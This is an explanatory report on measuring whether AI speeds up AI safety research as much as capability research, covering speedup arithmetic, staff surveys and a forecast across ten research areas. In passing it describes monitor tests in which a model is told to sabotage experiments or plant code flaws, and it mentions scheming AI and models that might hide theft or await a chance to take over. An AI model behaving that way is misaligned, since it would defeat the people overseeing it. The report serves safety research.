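# Measuring How Much AI Speeds Up Safety Research Compared with Capability Research

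## Why measure AI's help to safety research separately?

Capability research aims to make AI systems perform tasks better or more cheaply, while safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and safety evaluation (testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour). The same companies often do both kinds of research with much the same tools, which since about 2023 have included AI systems themselves.

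There are many partial answers to how much AI speeds up capability research, but few for safety research, and not everyone who writes about "AI R&D" includes safety research in the term. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts safety and security work as part of AI R&D, while *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to work that improves what AI systems can do. A published figure for the acceleration of AI R&D may therefore cover safety research, omit it, or include a small amount that nobody can separate out.

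### The stages of AI research

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers about their daily work. They described a cycle of forming a hypothesis, running experiments, looking at the results and starting again. Coming up with ideas mattered a great deal but seemed to take little of the time. Writing and debugging code took far more, even for senior people. One participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a technique that saves computation by having a language model relate each word to only some of the others.

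AI's role in AI research began with coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how coding changed at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023, people wrote the code. Then chatbots supplied snippets, which people pasted into their editors. From 2025, coding agents (programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands by itself) wrote whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents.

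*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, turns this progression into a scale. It lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where nobody uses AI, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 2, AI assists while a person leads. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, AI leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. By Anthropic's own rating on this scale, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, collaborated on more than 90%, and ran none of it autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

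Averages like these hide differences between the stages of research. People have kept the most control over choosing what to try. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had wandered into a detour, and showed its models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The sample favors the models because Anthropic picked moments where the human had gone wrong. On 127 other moments where the human's next step was strong, the models won only about a fifth of the time.

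At the design stage, agents write the code and produce the data. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading developer said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks for training a model by trial and error), far more than he could have made alone. Running experiments includes noticing when they break. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days the company would normally expect. In analysis, models draw graphs, look for patterns across runs and act as AI judges, grading the output of other models.

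In a day of capability work, a researcher might be given a program that trains a small AI model and asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise, and the model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't show how much faster a real training run would go, but timing the program shows clearly whether it got faster.

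A safety researcher might spend the day testing a monitor, a system that watches AI agents for sabotage. Chan and colleagues describe experiments of this sort. Researchers build an isolated copy of the company's research environment, instruct a model to spoil experiments or plant hidden flaws in the code, and count what share of the bad actions the monitor catches. The result is also a number, say 90%, but it is much harder to interpret. The monitor may be good, or the attacks may have been weak. The isolated copy may differ from the real environment in ways that change how the model behaves, and the experiment does not show whether any model would attempt sabotage without being told to. An AI agent can write the code for both the capability experiment and the safety experiment, but resolving these doubts about the safety result could easily take longer than writing the code.

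Some work serves both purposes. For example, methods for grading AI output that is hard for people to judge can help developers catch a misbehaving model and train a more capable one. Anyone who compares the two fields must therefore state how they sorted the tasks, as Anthropic did when it categorized a week of its research computing in July 2026. KSL reports that Anthropic classified work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally.

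### Two ways of dividing the work

In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In what he calls number-go-up domains, results have a clear score that anyone can read. His standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text, and the exercise in speeding up training code is another. Some safety work fits too, such as trying to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users or cheats on tests meant to measure it.

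Most experimental research has no single score of that kind. People have to judge whether the experiment was good, what the results mean and what to try next. Carlsmith considers this ordinary empirical science and is fairly optimistic about it, because physicists and biologists have a decent record of agreeing on which work holds up. He puts a lot of alignment research in this category, along with parts of capability research, since improving a model also takes taste and interpretation. The monitor test also belongs in this category, even though it has a 90% figure.

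Conceptual research addresses questions that neither experiment nor proof can settle by the time someone has to judge them. People reach a view by thinking and arguing, and they get no later answer to check it against. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include identifying threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause harm) and writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Experts persistently disagree about such work. Some questions do become testable, though. As models have improved, researchers have begun to test ideas about deceptive AI that were once pure theory.

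Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, divides the field differently, into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running alignment experiments, taking the aim as given. Conceptual research works out what the aim should be, how to reach it and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt compares direct work to engineering and empirical research to science.

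Cotton-Barratt groups the design of metrics, benchmarks and evaluations with conceptual research, although researchers now do it during their experimental work and it is often the hardest part of that work. He groups it this way because he can easily imagine AI automating the rest of an experiment and leaving the choice of metric to people.

Anthropic published an example of this division in April 2026. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the agents did the empirical work and the people did the conceptual work. In Carlsmith's terms, the people had turned a research question into a number-go-up task before the agents started. Someone who timed only the agents would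 undercount the time the safety research took, because they would miss whatever time people spent on the rubric.

The categories in the two schemes do not match neatly. "Conceptual" is broader in Cotton-Barratt's scheme because it includes creating a score, which Carlsmith would file under number-go-up. Direct work has no category of its own in Carlsmith's scheme and could fall under any of them. Carlsmith's scheme has a practical advantage for comparing safety with capability because it applies to both fields, so a researcher can compare a number-go-up task in one with a number-go-up task in the other. Cotton-Barratt's scheme covers only alignment, but it is better at showing which part of a safety project someone has left out of a time measurement.

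### Why the comparison matters

AI developers hope to use AI labour to keep safety work from falling behind capability work. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in 2022 for aiming first at a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Carlsmith develops this idea by proposing to build AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, then use it to work out how to make much more powerful systems safe. He thinks this is a better target than building an aligned superintelligence without AI help, because anyone who could do that could also build the more modest research system, which would speed up the remaining work.

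Capability research can also use AI labour. If AI massively speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labour, Carlsmith expects disaster unless safety turns out to need little work or developers hold back capability development.

The plan can fail even when AI speeds up both kinds of research. As an invented example, suppose that without AI, a dangerous capability is three years away and the safety method for handling it takes two years to develop, so the method is ready a year early. If AI makes capability research three times as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast, the capability arrives after twelve months and the method after sixteen, which is four months too late. Someone who measured only the speedup in safety research would not foresee this delay, because it also depends on the speedup in capability research.

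Measuring AI's help to capability research may not show how much it helps safety research, because some safety research is conceptual. Cotton-Barratt expects conceptual research, including the choice of metrics, to be trickier to automate, since it gives no verifiable signal of progress. He argues that the abilities an AI system needs for empirical alignment research overlap very heavily with those it needs for capability research, so automated capability researchers could also run alignment experiments. If all safety research were empirical, careful measurement of capability research might be enough for both. But even for empirical research, shared abilities are only a reason to expect similar speedups, which would still need to be measured.

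Some of the definitions that companies act on concern only capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more powerful models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when overall capability progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company would meet this threshold whether safety research had tripled in speed or not sped up at all.

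In March 2026, Chan and colleagues found little data on the effects of automating AI research, as opposed to its extent, and said it was unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. They advised companies to track the difference. They thought the easiest ways to do so were to test AI systems on tasks from both safety and capability research and to survey staff by team. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would take much more effort. They also noted a shortage of suitable tests for work such as interpretability, which makes it harder to compare AI systems' performance across the two fields.

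### Some statistical terms

A counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise, in this case how the work would have gone without AI, and nobody can observe it directly. When Anthropic polled its research staff in March 2026, it asked how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have been working on regardless. The staff had to imagine their output without AI. Sometimes it is also unclear which alternative to imagine. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the company offers it as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. AI saved an estimated four years if the alternative was a person doing the same job, but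 if the alternative was leaving the errors unfixed, it saved no time and its benefit was the fixes themselves.

In a controlled study, some participants work with AI while a control group does the same kind of tasks without it, so researchers can observe how the work goes without AI instead of imagining it. If the researchers assign people or tasks at random, the two groups should have similar skill and task difficulty on average, and a difference in their results larger than chance would produce is probably due to the AI. Comparing safety research with capability research requires a control group in each field, because if safety tasks take longer than capability tasks when everyone has AI, they may have been longer tasks to begin with.

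Any such study samples a limited number of people and tasks, and another sample would give a somewhat different answer. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. People also use the term more loosely for a range that they think contains the true value. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that capability is advancing roughly twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) puts an interval of about 1.3 to 3 around it. Much of METR's evidence had several plausible interpretations, so this range presumably rests on judgement as well as calculation.

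Uncertainty grows when one estimate is divided by another. Suppose a second study found that safety research had also doubled its pace, with the same interval of 1.3 to 3 and with errors unrelated to those of the first. The estimated ratio of the two speedups would be 1, with an interval of about 0.55 to 1.8. Even though the two studies agreed, AI could be helping safety research a little over half as much as capability research, or nearly twice as much.

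## What counts as a speedup?

The simplest definition of speedup is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, at equal quality. If a task takes ten hours without AI and four with it, the speedup is 2.5. The relative speedup is the speedup of safety research divided by the speedup of capability research, so a figure below 1 means that AI speeds up safety research less than capability research. People also use "speedup" for changes in output per hour, in the rate of sound results and in the pace of a whole field. These can all differ for the same piece of work, so dividing one speedup by another makes sense only if both measure the same thing.

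### Four quantities that come apart

Suppose a safety researcher has a week to check records of an AI agent's work for signs of deception. Without AI she can check 20 records, and with AI she can check 200 equally well. If the agent is deceptive in 2% of records, her chance of finding at least one case rises from about 33% to 98%.

The project takes a week either way because she used all the time AI saved her to be more thorough, so comparing start and end dates would show no speedup. But she reads ten times as many records per hour, so she would finish a fixed task, such as reading 20 records, ten times as fast. Her chance of catching the deception has also roughly tripled. Whether safety research as a whole moves any faster depends on things outside the project, such as whether anyone was waiting for the answer.

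Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their work with Claude. For almost every category of task, they reported a modest drop in time spent and a larger increase in output. Some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to clean up its code. But some also said they tested their work more thoroughly or kept working on problems they would once have abandoned. Both would appear as extra hours in a time log, although only the cleanup is time lost to using AI.

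Output per hour can also rise without any single task getting faster. A researcher who runs four agents at once may finish four experiments in a day even if each takes as long as before. Kwa (2026) distinguishes serial uplift, where AI is as useful as having every researcher work N times faster, from parallel uplift, where it is as useful as having N times as many researchers. The difference matters when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, because those experiments can't be run at the same time.

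Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of research that AI performs, which is not a speedup either. Suppose AI took over work that used to fill 26% of a team's hours, needed no human time, and left everything else at the old speed. A hundred hours of the team's work would then take 74, a speedup of 1.35. If supervising the AI took the team as long as doing the work themselves, there would be no speedup, though AI would still perform 26% of the research.

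### A project made of parts

Most projects mix work that AI speeds up a lot with work that it barely helps. To find the overall speedup, start with a project that takes T hours without AI. If one part takes a share w of those hours and AI makes it s times as fast, that part now takes wT / s hours. Adding up the parts gives the new total, and dividing T by that total gives the speedup. T cancels out, leaving:

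overall speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + w₃/s₃ + …)

*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the formula for the overall speedup when work has two parts and AI speeds up only one of them. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

Two hypothetical projects each take 100 hours without AI. AI makes coding five times as fast and reading twice as fast, but it doesn't speed up judgement, which here means deciding what to test and how to interpret the results.

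| Part | Speedup of this part | Safety project (hours) | Capability project (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 40 → 8 | 70 → 14 |
| Reading | 2 | 20 → 10 | 10 → 5 |
| Judgement | 1 | 40 → 40 | 20 → 20 |
| Total | | 100 → 58 | 100 → 39 |

The speedup is 100/58, or 1.72, for the safety project and 100/39, or 2.56, for the capability project. The relative speedup is 0.67. AI is equally good at coding for both projects, and the safety project gains less only because it contains less coding and more judgement.

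The parts of a project that AI does not speed up limit the project's overall speedup. Even if coding and reading took no time at all, the safety project would still need its 40 hours of judgement, so its speedup could never exceed 2.5. The limit for the capability project is 5. As AI gets better at coding and reading, both projects speed up, but the relative speedup falls towards 0.5. With coding 50 times as fast and reading 20 times as fast, the speedups would be 2.39 for safety and 4.57 for capability, and the relative speedup would be 0.52.

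By the same arithmetic, doubling the coding speedup from 5 to 10 would save the safety project only four more hours, while doubling the speed of judgement would save it 20. Doubling the speed of judgement in both projects would raise the relative speedup to 0.76. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit. As Claude helped its staff produce more code, human review of the code became a new bottleneck.

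### Checking, rework and waiting

The coding speedup of 5 is right only if it includes everything people do to get working code. Suppose the safety project's 40 hours of coding become one hour of instructing an agent, four hours in which it writes the code, two of checking the code and one of fixing mistakes. The total is eight hours, which is a speedup of 5. Timing only the agent would give a speedup of 10.

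The research nonprofit METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. METR (2026) argues that converting a time horizon into a research speedup would require knowing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand. A system with twice the time horizon may need half as many human interventions, but it will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take longer. METR also notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are damaging and hard to spot.

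Chan and colleagues propose software that would log how researchers divide their day, with separate categories for directing AI tools, reviewing their output and debugging it. Some of this work wasn't part of the original project, so it has no share w in the formula. The simplest fix is to add the new hours to the total. The formula can also handle parts that slow down. If AI produces so many results that judgement in the safety project takes 50 hours instead of 40, the project takes 68 hours and its speedup falls to 1.47.

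Another choice is whether to count time spent waiting for computation. Suppose each project also has 30 hours of waiting for training runs to finish, which AI doesn't shorten. The safety project goes from 130 hours to 88 and the capability project from 130 to 69, so the speedups are 1.48 and 1.88, and the relative speedup is 0.78 instead of 0.67. The 30 hours should count if the aim is to know when each project will finish, but not if the aim is to know how much labour it used and the researchers did other useful work while they waited.

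### Counting errors as well as hours

All these speedups assume that the results are as good with AI as without it. Suppose that 90% of the safety project's results were sound without AI, but only 72% are sound with it, while the capability project's quality stays level. Establishing such percentages for safety research is a separate problem. Without AI, 100 hours of safety work produced 0.90 sound results on average, counting one result per project. With AI, 100 hours is enough for 1.72 projects, which yield 1.24 sound results. The quality-adjusted speedup, meaning the change in the rate of sound results, is 1.24 / 0.90, or 1.38. The relative speedup therefore falls from 0.67 to 0.54.

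The team could instead keep checking until 90% of its results were sound again. If this took 14.5 extra hours per project, the total would be 72.5 hours and the speedup would be the same 1.38. If it took less, checking would give a larger speedup than accepting the errors.

This calculation treats an unsound result as worth nothing, which may be too generous. A false finding that a monitor catches sabotage could lead a company to rely on that monitor. If every unsound result cancelled out the benefit of a sound one, AI would reduce the net yield of a safety project from 0.80 to 0.44. The quality-adjusted speedup would then be 0.95, meaning that AI would slightly slow safety research even though every project finished sooner.

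Quality can also improve. The researcher who read 200 records instead of 20 didn't finish any sooner, but her conclusion was much more likely to be right.

### When effort can move between parts

The bottleneck formula assumes that every project needs the same amount of coding, reading and judgement as before. Economists call such inputs strict complements. Kwa compares them to left and right shoes, since more of one is no use without more of the other. Inputs that can replace one another, like butter and margarine, are substitutes.

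In research, extra coding can probably replace some judgement, but not all of it. A researcher testing a monitor could think hard about which kind of sabotage is most likely and test that, or could have AI write code for 50 kinds and test them all. Someone would still have to decide whether the 50 attacks resemble anything a real model would do.

Cunningham gives a formula that covers the whole range, which extends to several parts as follows:

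gain in output = (w₁s₁^(ε−1) + w₂s₂^(ε−1) + …)^(1/(ε−1))

Here ε, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily one kind of work can take the place of another. The formula assumes that people divide their time so as to get the most out of it. When ε is 0, it reduces to the bottleneck formula. When ε is exactly 1, it becomes each part's speedup raised to the power of its share, all multiplied together, and people go on dividing their time as they did before AI. For the two projects, it gives these results:

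| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Safety gain | Capability gain | Safety gain divided by capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1.72 | 2.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 2.93 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 3.31 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 3.90 | 0.72 |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Both gains grow as it becomes easier to substitute one task for another, but their ratio hardly changes until ε is well above 1. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, the ratio reaches 1 because both teams would only code. Even at ε = 2, the safety team would spend 71% of its time coding and only 14% on judgement, which seems a poor way to do research whose main difficulty is interpreting the results.

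The strictest case also looks unlikely, at least at Anthropic, where Kwa finds code output has grown too much for coding and other work to be strict complements. A bigger worry for the comparison is that ε may differ between fields. If judgement is irreplaceable in the safety project (ε of 0) but partly replaceable in the capability project (ε of 1), the ratio is 1.72 / 3.31, or 0.52.

### Old tasks and new tasks

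Once people shift their effort between tasks, the speedup also depends on which set of tasks one measures. METR (2026), in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, describes a software engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, so they now produce four documents and eight pull requests.

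The old set of tasks took eight hours and would now take six with AI, a speedup of 1.33. The new set takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a speedup of 1.5. Both calculations are correct, and the gap between them widens as AI gets better. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the speedup is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones.

The increase in the value of the engineer's day lies between the two. The engineer could do the old tasks in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same, so the day must be worth at least 1.33 times as much, and a better mix of tasks can only add to that. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new set in eight hours but chose a different mix, presumably because that mix was worth at least as much. So the value can have risen by a factor of 1.5 at most.

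*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this ordering under two main assumptions: people use their time to get the most value, and doubling every task doubles the value. Economists have long known the same result for the cost of living, where the measured change depends on whether one prices the goods people bought before prices changed or those they bought afterwards. METR warns that the order could reverse in practice, because people choose tasks according to how much they think AI helps, and may also use AI to learn.

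Measuring safety and capability research on different kinds of tasks can reverse the conclusion about which one AI speeds up more. Suppose both of the invented 100-hour projects belong to teams that keep dividing their time as they did before AI. In 100 hours, the safety team now does coding that used to take 200 hours, reading that used to take 40 and judgement that still takes 40. That is 280 hours of work at the old speeds, a new-task speedup of 2.8. The capability team's figure is 3.9. Using the same kind of task for both teams gives a relative speedup of 0.67 on old tasks and 0.72 on new ones. But someone who took the new-task figure for safety from one study and the old-task figure for capability from another would get 2.8 / 2.56, or 1.09, and conclude that AI was helping safety research more. Combining the old-task figure for safety with the new-task figure for capability would give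 0.44.

New tasks can exaggerate the gain without limit if AI makes it very quick to do something that nobody would otherwise have done. Cunningham and Whitfill call these Cadillac tasks. In Cunningham's example, someone spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT write literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. They seem to do sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day, but they haven't become twice as productive, because the reviews weren't worth eight hours of work.

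Safety researchers have tasks like this too. Anthropic found that its alignment and safety teams often used Claude to build visual displays of their data. If a display would take 40 hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, the speedup is 40-fold. A researcher who would not have built it by hand, but thinks it worth building now, presumably values it at between one and 40 hours of other work. Staff across the company estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

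The wording of a survey can change its result. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answers were that AI made their tasks 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. METR had expected this gap because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that matter less. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys may also have had such tasks in mind, although the March 2026 poll asked about projects they would have worked on regardless.

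Records of AI use have the same bias, since they contain only the tasks people chose to give to AI. METR (2026) estimated from the coding sessions of seven of its technical staff that AI had cut the time for assisted tasks by factors of about 1.5 to 13. It treated these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

### From projects to the pace of a field

A field can speed up less than the people in it, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of AI R&D is proportional to (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With computing power held fixed, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace.

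Safety research may follow a different formula. Suppose, for illustration, that it depends much more on thinking than on computing, so that the exponent on labour is 0.9. If everyone in each field gained as much as that field's invented project, the pace of safety research would rise by a factor of 1.63 and that of capability research by 1.68. The two fields would speed up almost equally, even though the relative speedup of individual projects would still be 0.67.

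METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic measures the pace of capability progress. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. When METR included models from other companies, its estimate of the overall acceleration fell from a factor of 2 to 1.4.

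The size of a speedup also depends on the baseline. Mowshowitz reports that METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already used AI. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff thought that Claude was raising their productivity by 50%. Doubling the pace of that period is therefore different from doubling the pace of research without AI.

### Hours or sound results?

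Time is a practical measure because an hour is the same unit in both fields, so nobody has to decide whether an interpretability result is worth more than a cheaper way to train a model. Timing people is also easy, and two observers with a clock will agree. The result is available the day the work ends, whereas errors in a scientific paper may come to light only long after publication, as Chan and colleagues point out. Hours are the right measure for a manager who has already decided which evaluations to run and wants to know how many people the work will need.

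Time measurements miss some of the effort that research takes. Chan and colleagues note that a researcher may spend fewer hours on a task but more mental effort reviewing AI output, and that software can't log the thinking people do away from their desks. A more serious problem is that people can finish sooner by accepting weaker evidence. If this happens more in safety research, where weak evidence is harder to notice, measuring hours will overstate how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capability research.

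A company that wants to know whether its safety methods will be ready before a dangerous capability arrives needs to know the rate of sound results and how much calendar time waiting adds. METR prefers measuring value to measuring speed for a similar reason, because value is closer to what people running surveys want to know, but it finds that value is harder for respondents to think about. A quality-adjusted figure also depends on who grades the work. If graders miss more errors in safety results than in capability results, the adjustment for safety will be too small, and the estimated speedup of safety research relative to capability research will again be too high.

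Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty when they can agree on a standard in advance and time the work, including checking and rework, until it meets that standard. In the exercise of speeding up training code, the standard is a target speed and a set of correctness checks. But experts may not agree on when an account of how an AI system might cause harm is finished, and until they do, there is no clear point at which to stop timing the work.

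## Why might safety and capability work speed up by different amounts?

In the invented example of two 100-hour projects, AI helped the safety project less because that project involved less coding and more judgement. The difference in speedup between the fields could also depend on how clearly and quickly researchers can tell whether an idea worked, how long each task takes, how much the work depends on computing power, how easily researchers can split it among many AI agents, how many easy ideas remain untried, and whether researchers can use the best models. Some of these factors probably favour capability research and others safety research.

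A difference between safety and capability research affects their relative speedup only if it changes how much AI helps. For example, if a safety question takes twice as long to answer as a capability question, both with and without AI, the two speedups are equal.

### A forecast for ten areas of research

Jan Wehner tried to predict the order in which ten areas of AI research would reach a tenfold speedup from AI. An area reaches that point when it makes in one year the progress that would take ten years with current tools, which already include some AI. He gave no dates, and he expected much the same order for any speedup between twofold and thirtyfold.

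Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for features that make a speedup easier. Feedback quality and low dependence on computing power had the largest weights, at 2.5 each, followed by reliance on engineering rather than insight (1.5) and short tasks (1). The remaining weights were 0.5 for companies' commercial incentive to automate the area, 0.4 for a low risk that scheming AI (AI that secretly pursues aims of its own) would sabotage the work, and 0.2 for the amount of data available for training AI to do the work.

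To choose the ratings, Wehner skimmed papers and AI-written reports on each area. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings, and gave his own judgement five eighths of the weight and theirs the other three eighths combined. The overall score is the weighted average of the seven ratings.

| Area | Field | Feedback quality | Low dependence on computing power | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
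| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps) | Capability | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capability | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capability | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training (later training that shapes behaviour and skills) | Capability | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
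| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do) | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms (for the first, largest stage of training) | Capability | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

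Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. The two factors with the most weight nearly cancel out, because capability research gains 1.18 points from better feedback and safety research gains 1.05 from depending less on computing power. Most of the remaining difference comes from engineering, scheming and commercial incentive, which each add 0.30 to 0.38 points to capability research's lead, while task length adds only 0.01. If Wehner had given computing power a weight of about 5.4 instead of 2.5, the two averages would have been equal.

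Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and did one pilot interview. He was quite unsure of the weights and said his conclusions were sensitive to them. He also left out how well each kind of work can run in parallel, where people slow the process down, what partial automation does, and how researchers might move between areas. An advance in AI might also speed up all ten areas almost at once, which would make their order matter less. The scores also don't translate into speedups, so even if scores of 7 and 5 were accurate, we couldn't use them to work out how much earlier the higher-scoring area would speed up.

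### Would capability research keep its advantage?

Commenters questioned several of the forecast's factors. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind whose comments appear in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, at first thought that scheming explained most of the result. Wehner halved the weight of scheming and said that removing it entirely would not change his conclusion. By his published ratings, removing it would narrow the gap from 1.24 points to 0.94.

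Shah's objection about task length is stronger. He expected a period when AI does very well on tasks that take hours but fails on tasks that take months. Many kinds of alignment research could still proceed with short tasks, but capability researchers have to measure what their models can do. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, capability researchers have to run a new version on even harder tasks and wait for the results to see whether it is better. They would have to make those tests faster or find a quicker substitute.

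Shah made exceptions for two areas. Efficiency researchers hold a model's abilities constant, so they don't need to measure them again, and pre-training researchers can use the model's error in predicting text as their measure. For the other areas, he concluded that his objection was about feedback quality, the factor that most favours capability research in Wehner's scores. If post-training, data generation and scaffolding had feedback as poor as the safety average, capability research would score 5.83 instead of 6.45, which would halve its lead over safety research.

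This stage may not be far off. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, cited a METR time horizon of about 14.5 hours, which a colleague thought too high, and a doubling time of about 129 days. Some feedback in capability research is already slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Capability research also includes open-ended work, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research on their own.

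Another commenter objected that all of Wehner's capability areas involve improving the current kind of language model, and that inventing a new kind might take as much taste and insight as alignment theory. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if progress came from inventing new kinds of models.

Ben West asked whether safety tasks look short only because the field still has plenty of easy ideas to try, while capability researchers have used up theirs. If so, the advantage would fade as AI worked through the easy ideas. Shah meant a more lasting advantage. To learn whether a system is aligned or only waiting for a chance to take over, the natural test is to let it run until it could take over. That test would take very long and was never an option, so safety researchers use substitutes, many of which are quick.

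### Questions that are unsafe to test

Quick substitutes help only if they track what researchers want to know. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, doubts that they do. The note, written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the following argument:

1. AI can take over a task more easily if it can try something, see the outcome and adjust.
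2. Direct feedback tends to be dangerous, and safe feedback tends to be indirect. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may mislead.
3. Capability research has feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. Developers can train an AI to make money with a virtual trading account, then a real one, and then perhaps a whole company. Even the worth of a research idea shows up eventually in test scores.
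4. Some alignment questions may have no such feedback. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the design. Safe substitutes, such as rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers, may reward the wrong thing.
5. AI may therefore automate alignment research more slowly than capability research, and alignment could fail even if it was solvable in principle.

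Griffin claims only that the feedback is safe, not that making AI more capable is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, add that most sciences can recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. With alignment, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

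Suppose an AI agent is looking for a training method that keeps a model honest even when lying would benefit it and nobody would notice. The agent tries 100 methods and scores each on questions where the model has a motive to lie and the researchers know the truth. This part is no harder to automate than tuning a model to write better code. If the best method raises the share of honest answers from 80% to 95%, someone must then judge whether the improvement would hold in a model that ran a company's computer security and could conceal a theft. The direct test is to put the model in charge and wait, but if the method had failed, the company would find out through the damage the model caused.

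A capability team whose method raises a coding score must also judge whether the gain will carry over to customers' work. But the team can release the model, look at the results and withdraw it if they are poor. The two projects therefore differ in the final judgement. Someone who timed only the 100 trials would find similar speedups and miss the problem Griffin describes.

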